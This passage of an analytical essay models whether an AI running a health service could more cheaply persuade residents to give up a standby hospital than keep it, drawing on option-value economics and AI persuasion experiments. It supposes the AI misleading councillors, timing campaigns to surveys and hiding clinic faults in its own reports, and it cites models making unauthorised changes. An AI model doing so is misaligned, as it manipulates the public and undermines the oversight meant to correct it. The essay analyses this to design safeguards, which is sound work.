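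The price *c* has to include the cost of failed attempts. If each conversation costs $2 and one in fifty changes someone's mind, *c* is $100. It also has to include whatever the AI spends to get people into the conversation.

Shaping is cheaper than keeping the option when

*c* < (*K* − *q* × *F*) / (12 × *d* × *n*)

If there is no penalty and 10% of the persuaded residents revert each month, the AI has to win back 10,000 people a month, or 120,000 a year. It breaks even at $40 million divided by 120,000, or about $333 per changed mind. If 60% revert each month, it has to win back 720,000 a year, and the break-even price falls to about $56. Once the expected penalty reaches $40 million a year, persuasion can't be cheaper than keeping the hospital, even if changing minds costs nothing.

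These figures are the most the AI could afford to pay. Whether $56 is hard or easy to stay under depends on how much real campaigns spend to change one person's mind.

### How fade turns a purchase into a bill

Because the campaign's effect fades, the AI can't pay for residents' consent once and save $40 million every year from then on. If 10% of converts reverted each month, an AI that stopped its campaign would have about 28,000 of its 100,000 converts left after a year. If 60% reverted each month, it would have about two people left.

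Marketing researchers have long treated advertising in this way. *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018) builds on a standard model by Nerlove and Arrow, in which a company has a stock of goodwill that grows in proportion to advertising spending and shrinks in proportion to its current size as customers forget. To keep the stock level, the company must replace what customers forget, so the amount it spends depends on the size of the stock, the rate of forgetting and the price of each new unit. The term *d* × *n* × *c* has the same structure.

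Early losses stop mattering over a long enough run, so Theorem 1 ignores them and the formula leaves out the set-up cost of persuading everybody the first time, *n* × *c*. Adding the set-up cost back in and calculating the highest price per changed mind at which the AI breaks even, with no penalty, shows how long that run must be.

| Horizon | Nobody reverts | 10% revert each month | 60% revert each month |
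|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $400 | $182 | $49 |
| 5 years | $2,000 | $286 | $54 |
| 10 years | $4,000 | $308 | $55 |
| No end | no limit | $333 | $56 |

The theorem implies that a patient AI can afford to pay almost any amount to change what people want if nobody reverts. If the change fades, planning further ahead soon stops raising that amount. At 60% a month, an AI that plans for ten years can afford only $6 more per person than one that plans for a single year. The theorem's result therefore depends largely on its assumption that the change is permanent.

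However, the share of people who revert may not stay constant. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2012) examines a programme that repeatedly mailed American households reports comparing their energy use with other people's. At first, households cut their energy use when a report arrived, but the effort began to fade within two weeks. These cycles weakened as more reports came. When the reports stopped after two years, the remaining effect shrank by only 10% to 20% a year.

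If residents' views on the hospital became that durable, the formula's break-even price would rise to between $1,800 and $3,800. But at those prices the set-up cost would be between $180 million and $380 million, or roughly five to ten years of running the hospital, which is too much to reasonably leave out. Energy use is also an imperfect guide to attitudes, since a household can keep switching off lights out of habit without holding any opinion about it. The comparison still suggests that a long campaign might become cheaper to maintain as it goes on.

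The bill also depends on how the region checks demand. The formula applies when the AI must hold support below half all year. If the region surveys residents once a year, the AI can let them revert and persuade them again just before each survey. With 60% reverting each month, it then needs about 100,000 conversions a year instead of 720,000, and the break-even price rises from $56 to about $400. Unannounced surveys would remove most of this advantage.

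Permanent closure would be worse. The formula assumes that the hospital reopens once enough people want it again. If the doctors have retired and the buildings are gone, the AI needs a majority against the hospital only once, so fade doesn't matter, and the first column of the table applies even to residents who change their minds a month later. For a reversibility mandate, the assumption that the hospital can reopen may be the most important one in the comparison. A rule that the hospital can close only after several years of low demand would bring back the recurring cost, at least for those years.

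### What the formula omits

The single price per changed mind, *c*, is a simplification and is best read as an average. The AI would presumably start with residents who barely care about the hospital and then move on to more committed ones. Kunievsky's model reflects this by making each additional shift in opinion cost more than the last. In the version that Kunievsky solves numerically, moving twice as many people costs four times as much, and the last person costs twice the average. On that assumption, the cost of shaping would quadruple if 70% of residents wanted the hospital instead of 60%, whereas the simple formula only doubles it.

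The formula leaves out opponents who try to win support back. A nurses' union could spend money to restore support, and an AI that had stopped just below half would lose its savings as soon as the union won over a few hundred people. Kunievsky also considers two elites that take turns in power and want opposite things. Each may push opinion far enough past the halfway point that its rival would have to pay more to reverse the majority than the policy is worth. For the AI, doing the same means a larger *n*. When persuasion is cheap for both sides, however, no margin is wide enough to deter the rival, so cheap persuasion technology helps the AI less if the union can use it too.

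Residents also talk to one another. Carroll and colleagues model an AI's influence on one person, while *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues for studying whole populations, including how people are connected and how much they differ. These conversations could make it easier to change what residents want, if each convert persuades a neighbour, or harder, if neighbours persuade converts to change back. The formula treats the 100,000 residents as separate people, and it isn't obvious whether this makes its estimate too high or too low.

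The baseline may also move. If support would have fallen from 60% to 55% without any action by the AI, because people liked its clinics, *n* is 50,000 and the break-even prices double. If a scandal at a clinic would have raised support to 65%, *n* is 150,000 and the break-even prices fall by a third.

A designer could also limit influence directly instead of relying on its price. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on how far an AI may shift a person's preferences over a given period, and a second limit on each step. The AI could not then win over strongly committed residents, however much it spent. But it needs to change the minds of only 100,000 of the 600,000 who want the hospital, and many of those may be close to indifferent. It could shift each of them slightly, within the cap, and still bring support below half. A limit on the total shift across the region would be harder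 to get around.

Finally, the formula assumes that closing the hospital saves the whole $40 million. If the region needs most of the same buildings and staff for other purposes, closing it saves less, and changing minds has to cost less to be the cheaper option. With a saving of $10 million a year, the break-even prices fall from $333 and $56 to about $83 and $14.

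## What does it cost to keep an option open?

The $40 million a year for the standby hospital is an invented figure, and real costs of this kind vary widely. The money buys the option of changing course later, and economists have worked out when that option is worth the price.

### When waiting pays

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. People don't yet know how much they will come to value the land as it is, but they will know more later. Leaving it alone for now is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because people who wait can act on what they learn. Claude Henry published the same result that year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible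 decision. Later economists mostly traced Weisbrod's option value to people's dislike of risk, whereas quasi-option value exists even for people who don't mind risk.

Suppose the region is deciding about the next two years, and a hospital that closes can never reopen. There is a 20% chance that a serious fault in the AI clinics will come to light at the end of the first year. Having the hospital in the second year is worth $300 million if that happens and nothing if it doesn't.

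If the region had to commit today to both years, it should close the hospital, because the $80 million bill exceeds the expected benefit of $60 million. But it can also pay $40 million for the first year and then decide. It will pay for the second year only if a fault has been found, in which case it gains $260 million. At a 20% chance, that gain is worth $52 million today. Keeping the hospital for the first year therefore leaves the region $12 million better off than closing it, instead of $20 million worse off. The $32 million difference is the quasi-option value, which comes from the 80% chance that the region can skip the second year's bill.

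With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 15%, while committing to both years is worthwhile only above about 27%. Below 15%, the region should close the hospital at once. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

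The AI pays the $40 million but gets none of this value unless its objective includes it. It can also influence the council's calculation. If it persuades the councillors that the chance of a fault is 10%, they will close the hospital, and their arithmetic will be correct for that figure. The AI will have lowered demand for the hospital without changing what anyone ultimately cares about. If the AI also writes the reports on its own clinics, the region may never learn of a fault, and then waiting has no value.

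### Cash in Sweden

Keeping an option open can be costly because capacity stands idle, because people lose skills they don't use, because anyone who chooses the old service goes without a better one, or because a shared system costs each remaining user more as others leave. Cash in Sweden is a well-documented example of all but the loss of skills.

Many more people can support an option than use it. In 2025, 5% of Swedes had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop, down from 10% in 2023 and 40% fifteen years earlier, according to the *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Seven in ten households said they could manage without cash. Yet almost half of the people surveyed disliked its decline, up from 36% in 2022, and the Riksbank suggests that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine may be part of the reason.

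Sweden gives up fairly little efficiency by keeping cash in use. The Riksbank's *Cost of payments in Sweden* (2023) counts all the resources a payment uses, including the customer's time. In 2021, the average cost to society was 13.4 kronor for a cash payment and 4.4 for a card payment. In shops, it was 15.4 for cash and 3.7 for debit cards. If each of that year's 315 million cash payments had cost as little as a card payment, Sweden would have saved about 2.8 billion kronor, or 0.05% of GDP. That is roughly $30 per person, not far from the $40 per resident in the hospital example. The study counts only costs, and the Riksbank notes that cash may make payments more inclusive and more resilient.

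The cost of a cash payment depends heavily on how many other people use cash. Spending on depots, cash machines, transport and guards doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of payments, so the cost per payment rises as cash use falls. After inflation, the cost of paying a business in cash has almost tripled since 2002. Higher costs give shops more reason to refuse cash, which gives customers less reason to carry it, so cash use can fall further. About one in three Swedes who have wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused.

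By contrast, banks' total costs for cash fell by 2.7 billion kronor, or 80%, after 2009, according to the Riksbank's *Banks' costs for providing payment services*, partly because people used less cash and partly because banks changed how they handled it. This slightly weakens the case for goal-agnostic mandates. Such a mandate stops an AI from closing a service when demand falls, but if part of the cost depends on use, the AI still saves money when fewer people use the service.

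Spare capacity is easy to cut because nobody misses it until something breaks. Swedish banks must ensure that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. The regulator has calculated that they could close 838 cash machines in the three largest cities and still comply. In 2025 the company that runs most of the machines took over its own cash transport, and at times between May and September up to 30% of its machines were out of service. Some counties had only one or a few working machines left. The Riksbank reports that the banks still met the legal target. A county authority thinks this was largely because the count includes ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can withdraw money, and only when the till holds enough. A legal minimum level of access doesn't ensure spare capacity, so an AI looking for savings would probably cut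 that first.

The Riksbank has since opened two new cash offices, and it advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor per adult at home. Under the Swedish parliament's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash at staffed tills since 1 July 2026, and banks must offer places to deposit cash and services that supply shops with change.

With the new duty, Sweden has in effect adopted a reversibility mandate for cash, but part of it still depends on demand. The act, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), exempts a shop that could not stay open because of the cost of handling cash, so more shops might qualify as fewer customers pay in cash. The duty does not apply at all to a shop that replaces its cashiers with machines.

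### Doctors need patients

A hospital can pay to maintain its buildings, but its doctors also have to stay good at their work. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors at four Polish centres did colonoscopies without AI after the centres had begun using it to help spot growths in the bowel. They used the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

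*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study that compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. Among 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study wasn't randomised, and the season, a different mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the change. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

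A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9% and 36.3%, but this difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

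The Norwegian trial deserves somewhat more weight because the researchers planned it in advance and later took the AI away, but it was small. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. It is unclear whether routine use of AI erodes skill over a period of months.

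Neither study tested what would happen at a standby hospital. The Polish and Norwegian doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, but doctors at a hospital without patients would not. To keep them in practice, the region has to send them real patients, some of whom may get worse care. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost little by being treated without it. Less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it. They also most need the practice if the hospital is to keep running after its present staff leave.

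### What caution costs an AI

Keeping options open might also make an AI worse at its main task. Researchers first measured this cost in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an AI a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty is

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0)

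where *R* measures how easily the AI could get from one state to another, on a scale from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. At each step the AI receives its ordinary reward minus β × *d*, and a larger β makes it more cautious.

In one test, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the AI loses a point with every step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. With the penalty, the AI takes a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable, so it gives up very few points. But calculating the penalty exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than these toy worlds.

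Larger simulations gave less encouraging results at first. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a game full of fragile patterns that an AI could destroy by accident, and found that a penalty for side effects almost always reduced performance. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did better in the same game with attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue some other goal. They found that a single randomly generated goal was enough. With the default settings, the AI earned 98% as much reward as an AI without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. On one task it earned more than the AI without the penalty. On another, with more patterns to avoid, it earned less and took about 780 steps per episode instead of 472. When Turner and colleagues made the penalty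 severe enough, the AI stopped moving altogether.

In newer work, keeping options open often reduces performance only slightly. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) rewarded AI agents for finishing a task and penalised specific bad actions, such as deleting files. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.7 per attempt to 0.7. The success rate fell from 12% to 10%, which is within the noise, although a model that fails so often had little performance to lose. On simpler tasks, success stayed high while violations almost disappeared. Agents trained with only the penalties did nothing useful. These penalties cover actions listed in advance, which is easier than protecting options that nobody has thought of.

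Being able to undo mistakes can even improve performance. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gave a simple learning agent a way to roll back its actions in two test environments. The agent had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and earned 55–66% more reward.

Careful behaviour and task success also seem fairly separate in commercial models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 of them on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models met the goal in 89% of runs but made changes that the user hadn't authorised in 15%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both succeeded in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. A model can evidently be more careful without being much less successful.

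### Would a more capable AI keep options open for free?

If keeping options open is already this cheap, a much more capable AI might keep most of them open for almost nothing. It could maintain the standby hospital's buildings with robots and keep perfect records of how the old service worked. Persuasion might get cheaper too, but the claim holds only if it stays cheaper than upkeep. If 10% of persuaded residents revert each month, cutting the hospital's bill from $40 million to $4 million lowers the break-even price from $333 per changed mind to $33, so persuasion would also have to become ten times cheaper to stay as competitive as before.

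Software partly supports this reply. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an AI agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, so the agent can try again using what it has learned. But as *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out, restoring a checkpoint can't retract an email the agent has already sent. About half of the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had effects outside the user's workspace, where a rollback may not help.

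Some actions change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some can only be compensated for at a cost, and some can't be remedied. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states as a theorem that a better model can't reduce the cost of undoing an action that has no exact inverse. Only different tools can, such as an email program that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it. The theorem assumes the tools are fixed, but a capable AI could redesign them. Capability therefore probably helps most before the AI acts, while it can still choose a reversible method.

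Outside software, abundance makes it cheap to keep anything that people can copy or store, including medical records, drug stocks, spare beds and the plans of the old hospital. It helps much less with keeping an institution that depends on practice. A surgeon needs hours at the operating table, and those hours may get more expensive as the economy grows, because pay in other work rises. A better AI also increases what each patient gives up by seeing a human doctor. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from AI, but a much better system would presumably have helped them too, so their patients would have lost some benefit whenever they practised without it.

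Suppose $25 million of the hospital's bill pays for buildings and supplies and $15 million for doctors and nurses. If AI makes buildings and supplies 90% cheaper while human pay doubles, the bill falls only from $40 million to $32.5 million, and the break-even price from $333 to about $271. If persuasion also became ten times cheaper, it would compare better than before. More capable AI therefore strengthens the case for keeping options open where people can store what they need, and probably strengthens the case for persuasion where they have to keep practising.

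A capable AI might also overestimate what it has preserved. Krakovna and colleagues base their penalty on what the AI itself could still do. An AI able to rebuild the hospital within a month would incur almost no penalty for closing it, even if residents could never rebuild it without the AI's help. A mandate should therefore count only what people could do if the AI refused to help. Under that standard, the AI's growing abilities would make fewer options easier to preserve than they would under Krakovna and colleagues' penalty.

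Authority may be the hardest thing to keep in reserve, because greater wealth doesn't create more of it. Two courts can't both make the final ruling on the same case, and a standby court that never decides a case has no authority. The region could leave every tenth district under human management so that some people keep making real decisions. But the AI would then have no control in those districts, and the better it is at running a health service, the more their residents would lose by going without it.

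## How far can an AI move someone who is already talking to it?

The break-even prices are based on the assumption that an AI can change a resident's mind if it spends enough. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show fairly clearly how far one conversation can move someone who has agreed to have it.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They paid 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Across the versions tested, they moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's side. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points,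 perhaps partly because they had more room to move.

Conversation seems to persuade people more than a single message does. Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of chatting with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the 41% and 52% amount to only about three or four points on the scale, and a smaller study could easily miss a gap that small.

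Larger models were only a little more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to pick the reply it predicted would persuade best from a dozen or more options. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So an AI that runs a health service wouldn't need to be unusually intelligent to be persuasive. It might even become persuasive by accident, if its training rewarded whatever lowered hospital costs.

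Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point. That is mildly reassuring, but the models had only people's stated views and up to nine facts about them, such as age and party, which is far less information than a health service has about its patients.

### Against people who persuade for a living

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

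The AI still beat every group. The table gives the shift in points that each group achieved, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

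The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but gained only one point, which is within the margin of error.

Limiting the AI's length and speed made much more difference. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. A region could impose similar limits on its AI as a crude safeguard whenever the subject is the AI's own mandate, though the AI would still argue as well as a coached champion.

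The AI was also better at getting people to donate money. In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. However, the canvassers had to type and might have done better face to face.

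A phone call removes some of the AI's speed advantage, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues had AI callers argue with roughly 4,300 Americans about spending on defence or on aid to the poor. They published the experiment in *PNAS*, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*. The Russian newspaper Век reports in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) that the calls used GPT-4o, lasted two to three minutes and moved people towards the AI's side on average.

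Busby and colleagues found no overall difference in persuasiveness between male and female AI voices. *The Sound of Persuasion*, their laboratory's summary, adds that female voices were somewhat less persuasive when arguing for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. People also changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. The experiment shows that AI persuasion doesn't depend on text. It had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI would still persuade better than people when both have to speak.

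### From points on a scale to changed minds

A shift of 13 points on a scale doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) counted how many people ended up supporting or opposing a policy, which is closer to what we need for the hospital example. They tested seven of the most advanced models of 2025 across two experiments with 19,145 participants.

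Their first experiment compared AI with campaign advertising. A chat with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 14. On the minimum wage, the AI shifted opinion by 14 points and a video by about 6, although the video figure came from an earlier study. The video lasted at most a minute and the AI typically wrote over 600 words, so some of the AI's larger effect may come from people spending more time with it.

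In the second experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's own view. The share of people it won over ranged from 12% for xAI's Grok 4 to 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the AI needed between five and nine conversations to change one mind. The health service's AI needs to change about 100,000 minds. If it had one such conversation with each of the 600,000 residents who want the standby hospital, it would change between 71,000 and 112,000.

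The models did worse when they argued against a policy participants supported, persuading only 8% to 12% of them. At that rate, the same campaign would change between 47,000 and 71,000 minds. Both policies were liberal, so it is unclear whether support is generally harder to change than opposition or whether these particular supporters were harder to persuade. An AI that had every supporter's attention could still achieve most of its target in a single round.

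### Why volume seems to matter

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) appears to contradict these results. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

One reason is the age of the evidence. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the newer results to the use of better models in live conversation.

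Message length may matter as much. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. An AI that can't write more than its human rival is limited much like the one Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down, and the results were similar. The meta-analysis may therefore agree with the newer experiments more than it seems to.

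Hölbling and colleagues also found that AI did relatively better in conversation than in single messages once they accounted for the model and the topic. But they fitted several factors to only 12 results and warn that the analysis may not hold up. It ranks Claude models below GPT-4, for example, whereas Chen and colleagues found Claude the most persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and they estimate that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. People rated the slower AI's arguments as nearly 12 points weaker and felt they had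 learned less from it, but their enjoyment of the conversation fell by only about half as much.

Slowing the AI down also made its messages shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of length. Chen and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that facts make an AI more persuasive, because they used the same instruction to concentrate on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20% of people to 11%. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that urged people to act were much more persuasive. These are only correlations, and an AI might urge action mainly when the person already seems to agree.

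The evidence that volume helps is therefore better than the evidence that facts in particular do. Telling a model to use more facts could backfire if it makes the model sound like a debate opponent. Chen and colleagues found that conversations were less persuasive when the AI directly challenged people's views.

The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts, so an AI that had to tell the truth could probably still change many minds.

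People were also poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

The typical conversation with the debaters or the AI lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims is roughly one every 23 seconds. A resident could check any one claim, but not all 37, before answering. Even if every claim is true, an AI that argues this way is relying partly on her lack of time. Calling its claims "facts" therefore makes its method sound easier to distinguish from manipulation than it is.

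In a follow-up survey, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders. If the AI had simply overwhelmed people, one might expect them to change their minds back sooner.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

A council may judge demand by what people do instead of what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

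The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight approaches at getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the approaches, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for when to act, added 23.7 points. Across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions had no clear correlation with the effect on signatures.

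The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the region measures demand by survey, the AI has to change the minds of some of the 600,000 residents who want the hospital. If the council goes by petitions and letters, the AI could instead encourage the other 400,000 to write in. The nurses' union could likewise encourage the hospital's supporters, who are more numerous.

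### How quickly the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained one month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o. That loss is close to the faster rate in the cost comparison, 60% a month.

But the effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the contests with debaters and canvassers, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

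A loss of 60% of the effect in the first month and about 11% a month after that fits the results better than a steady loss of 60% a month, which would leave almost nothing after ten months. This estimate combines results from different models and different people, so it is only a rough guide.

If persuaded residents revert at those rates, the average convert stays persuaded for a little under five months, and the AI has to change about 260,000 minds a year to keep 100,000 on its side. With no penalty for getting caught, it breaks even at about $155 per changed mind, between the earlier figures of $56 and $333. The margin of error in the ten-month result alone means the break-even figure could be anywhere from about $87 to about $308. The estimate also assumes that people who revert are as easy to persuade the second time, which these experiments didn't test.

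Even the low end is above the $48 to $75 per voter that *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports from two survey experiments. But prices from experiments may not hold elsewhere, because *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that argued only when the subject came up had about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

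### Opinions on policies and the wish to keep a way back

Most of these experiments measured opinions on particular policies a few minutes after a conversation about them. The wish to keep choices reversible is a different kind of attitude, since it concerns who gets to decide, and people may hold it more firmly than a view on the minimum wage.

Firm attitudes seem to move less. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports on experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more. But likely Trump voters moved only 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Most had presumably made up their minds about Donald Trump long before.

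None of these studies measured whether an AI can make people more willing to give it authority, or less concerned about being able to overrule it. The closest evidence comes from two of the petitions, one opposing facial recognition and the other asking for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Both sought to give people more control over those in power, so they suggest that an AI could rally people to defend their ability to reverse decisions. They don't show that it could persuade people to give that ability up.

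*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) deals with attitudes to AI itself. It asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them and trying to change their opinion. Their answers can show how they feel about AI persuaders, but not whether an AI could change those feelings.

Giving someone more claims may work less well on their values than on their beliefs. Suppose one resident wants the standby hospital because she thinks the AI clinics miss too many tumours. If the AI gives her 37 claims about detection rates, they bear directly on her reason. Her neighbour wants the hospital because he thinks no community should depend on a single provider that it can't dismiss. He could accept all 37 claims and still want the hospital.

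The experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether an AI can change someone's values. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. These models were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But moral reframing doesn't try to change anyone's values, so this result is weak evidence about whether an AI could. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 article by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance. A stance on one moral question is still narrower than a general value such as independence.

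Figures about tumours reduce demand only for the hospital. The AI would gain more by changing how much residents care about having a way back in general, because a resident who no longer cares about that won't ask for the old courts or bus routes either.

The AI may not need to change the neighbour's values. He wants the standby hospital because he values independence and believes that the region couldn't dismiss the AI without the hospital. The AI could dispute only that belief, by arguing that the region could hire doctors from elsewhere within weeks. If he accepted this, he would value independence as much as before but would no longer think it required the hospital. He would also find the argument hard to check, because nobody can be sure how quickly the region could hire those doctors until it tries.

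## Why does AI persuasion achieve so little outside experiments?

People have to hear an AI's argument before it can change their minds, and outside experiments nobody pays them to listen. To test how much this matters, Kalla, a political scientist at Yale University, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered eight-week field experiment. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

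Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, so a shift of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero. The true effect could be two or three times larger and still be far below 0.36. A weak chatbot can't explain the result, because 21 points is slightly more than the best AI models of 2025 achieved in the laboratory. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

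At these rates, an AI that had one open conversation with each of the 600,000 residents who want the standby hospital would change about 126,000 minds, more than the 100,000 it needs. Eight weeks of covert argument would change about 6,000.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

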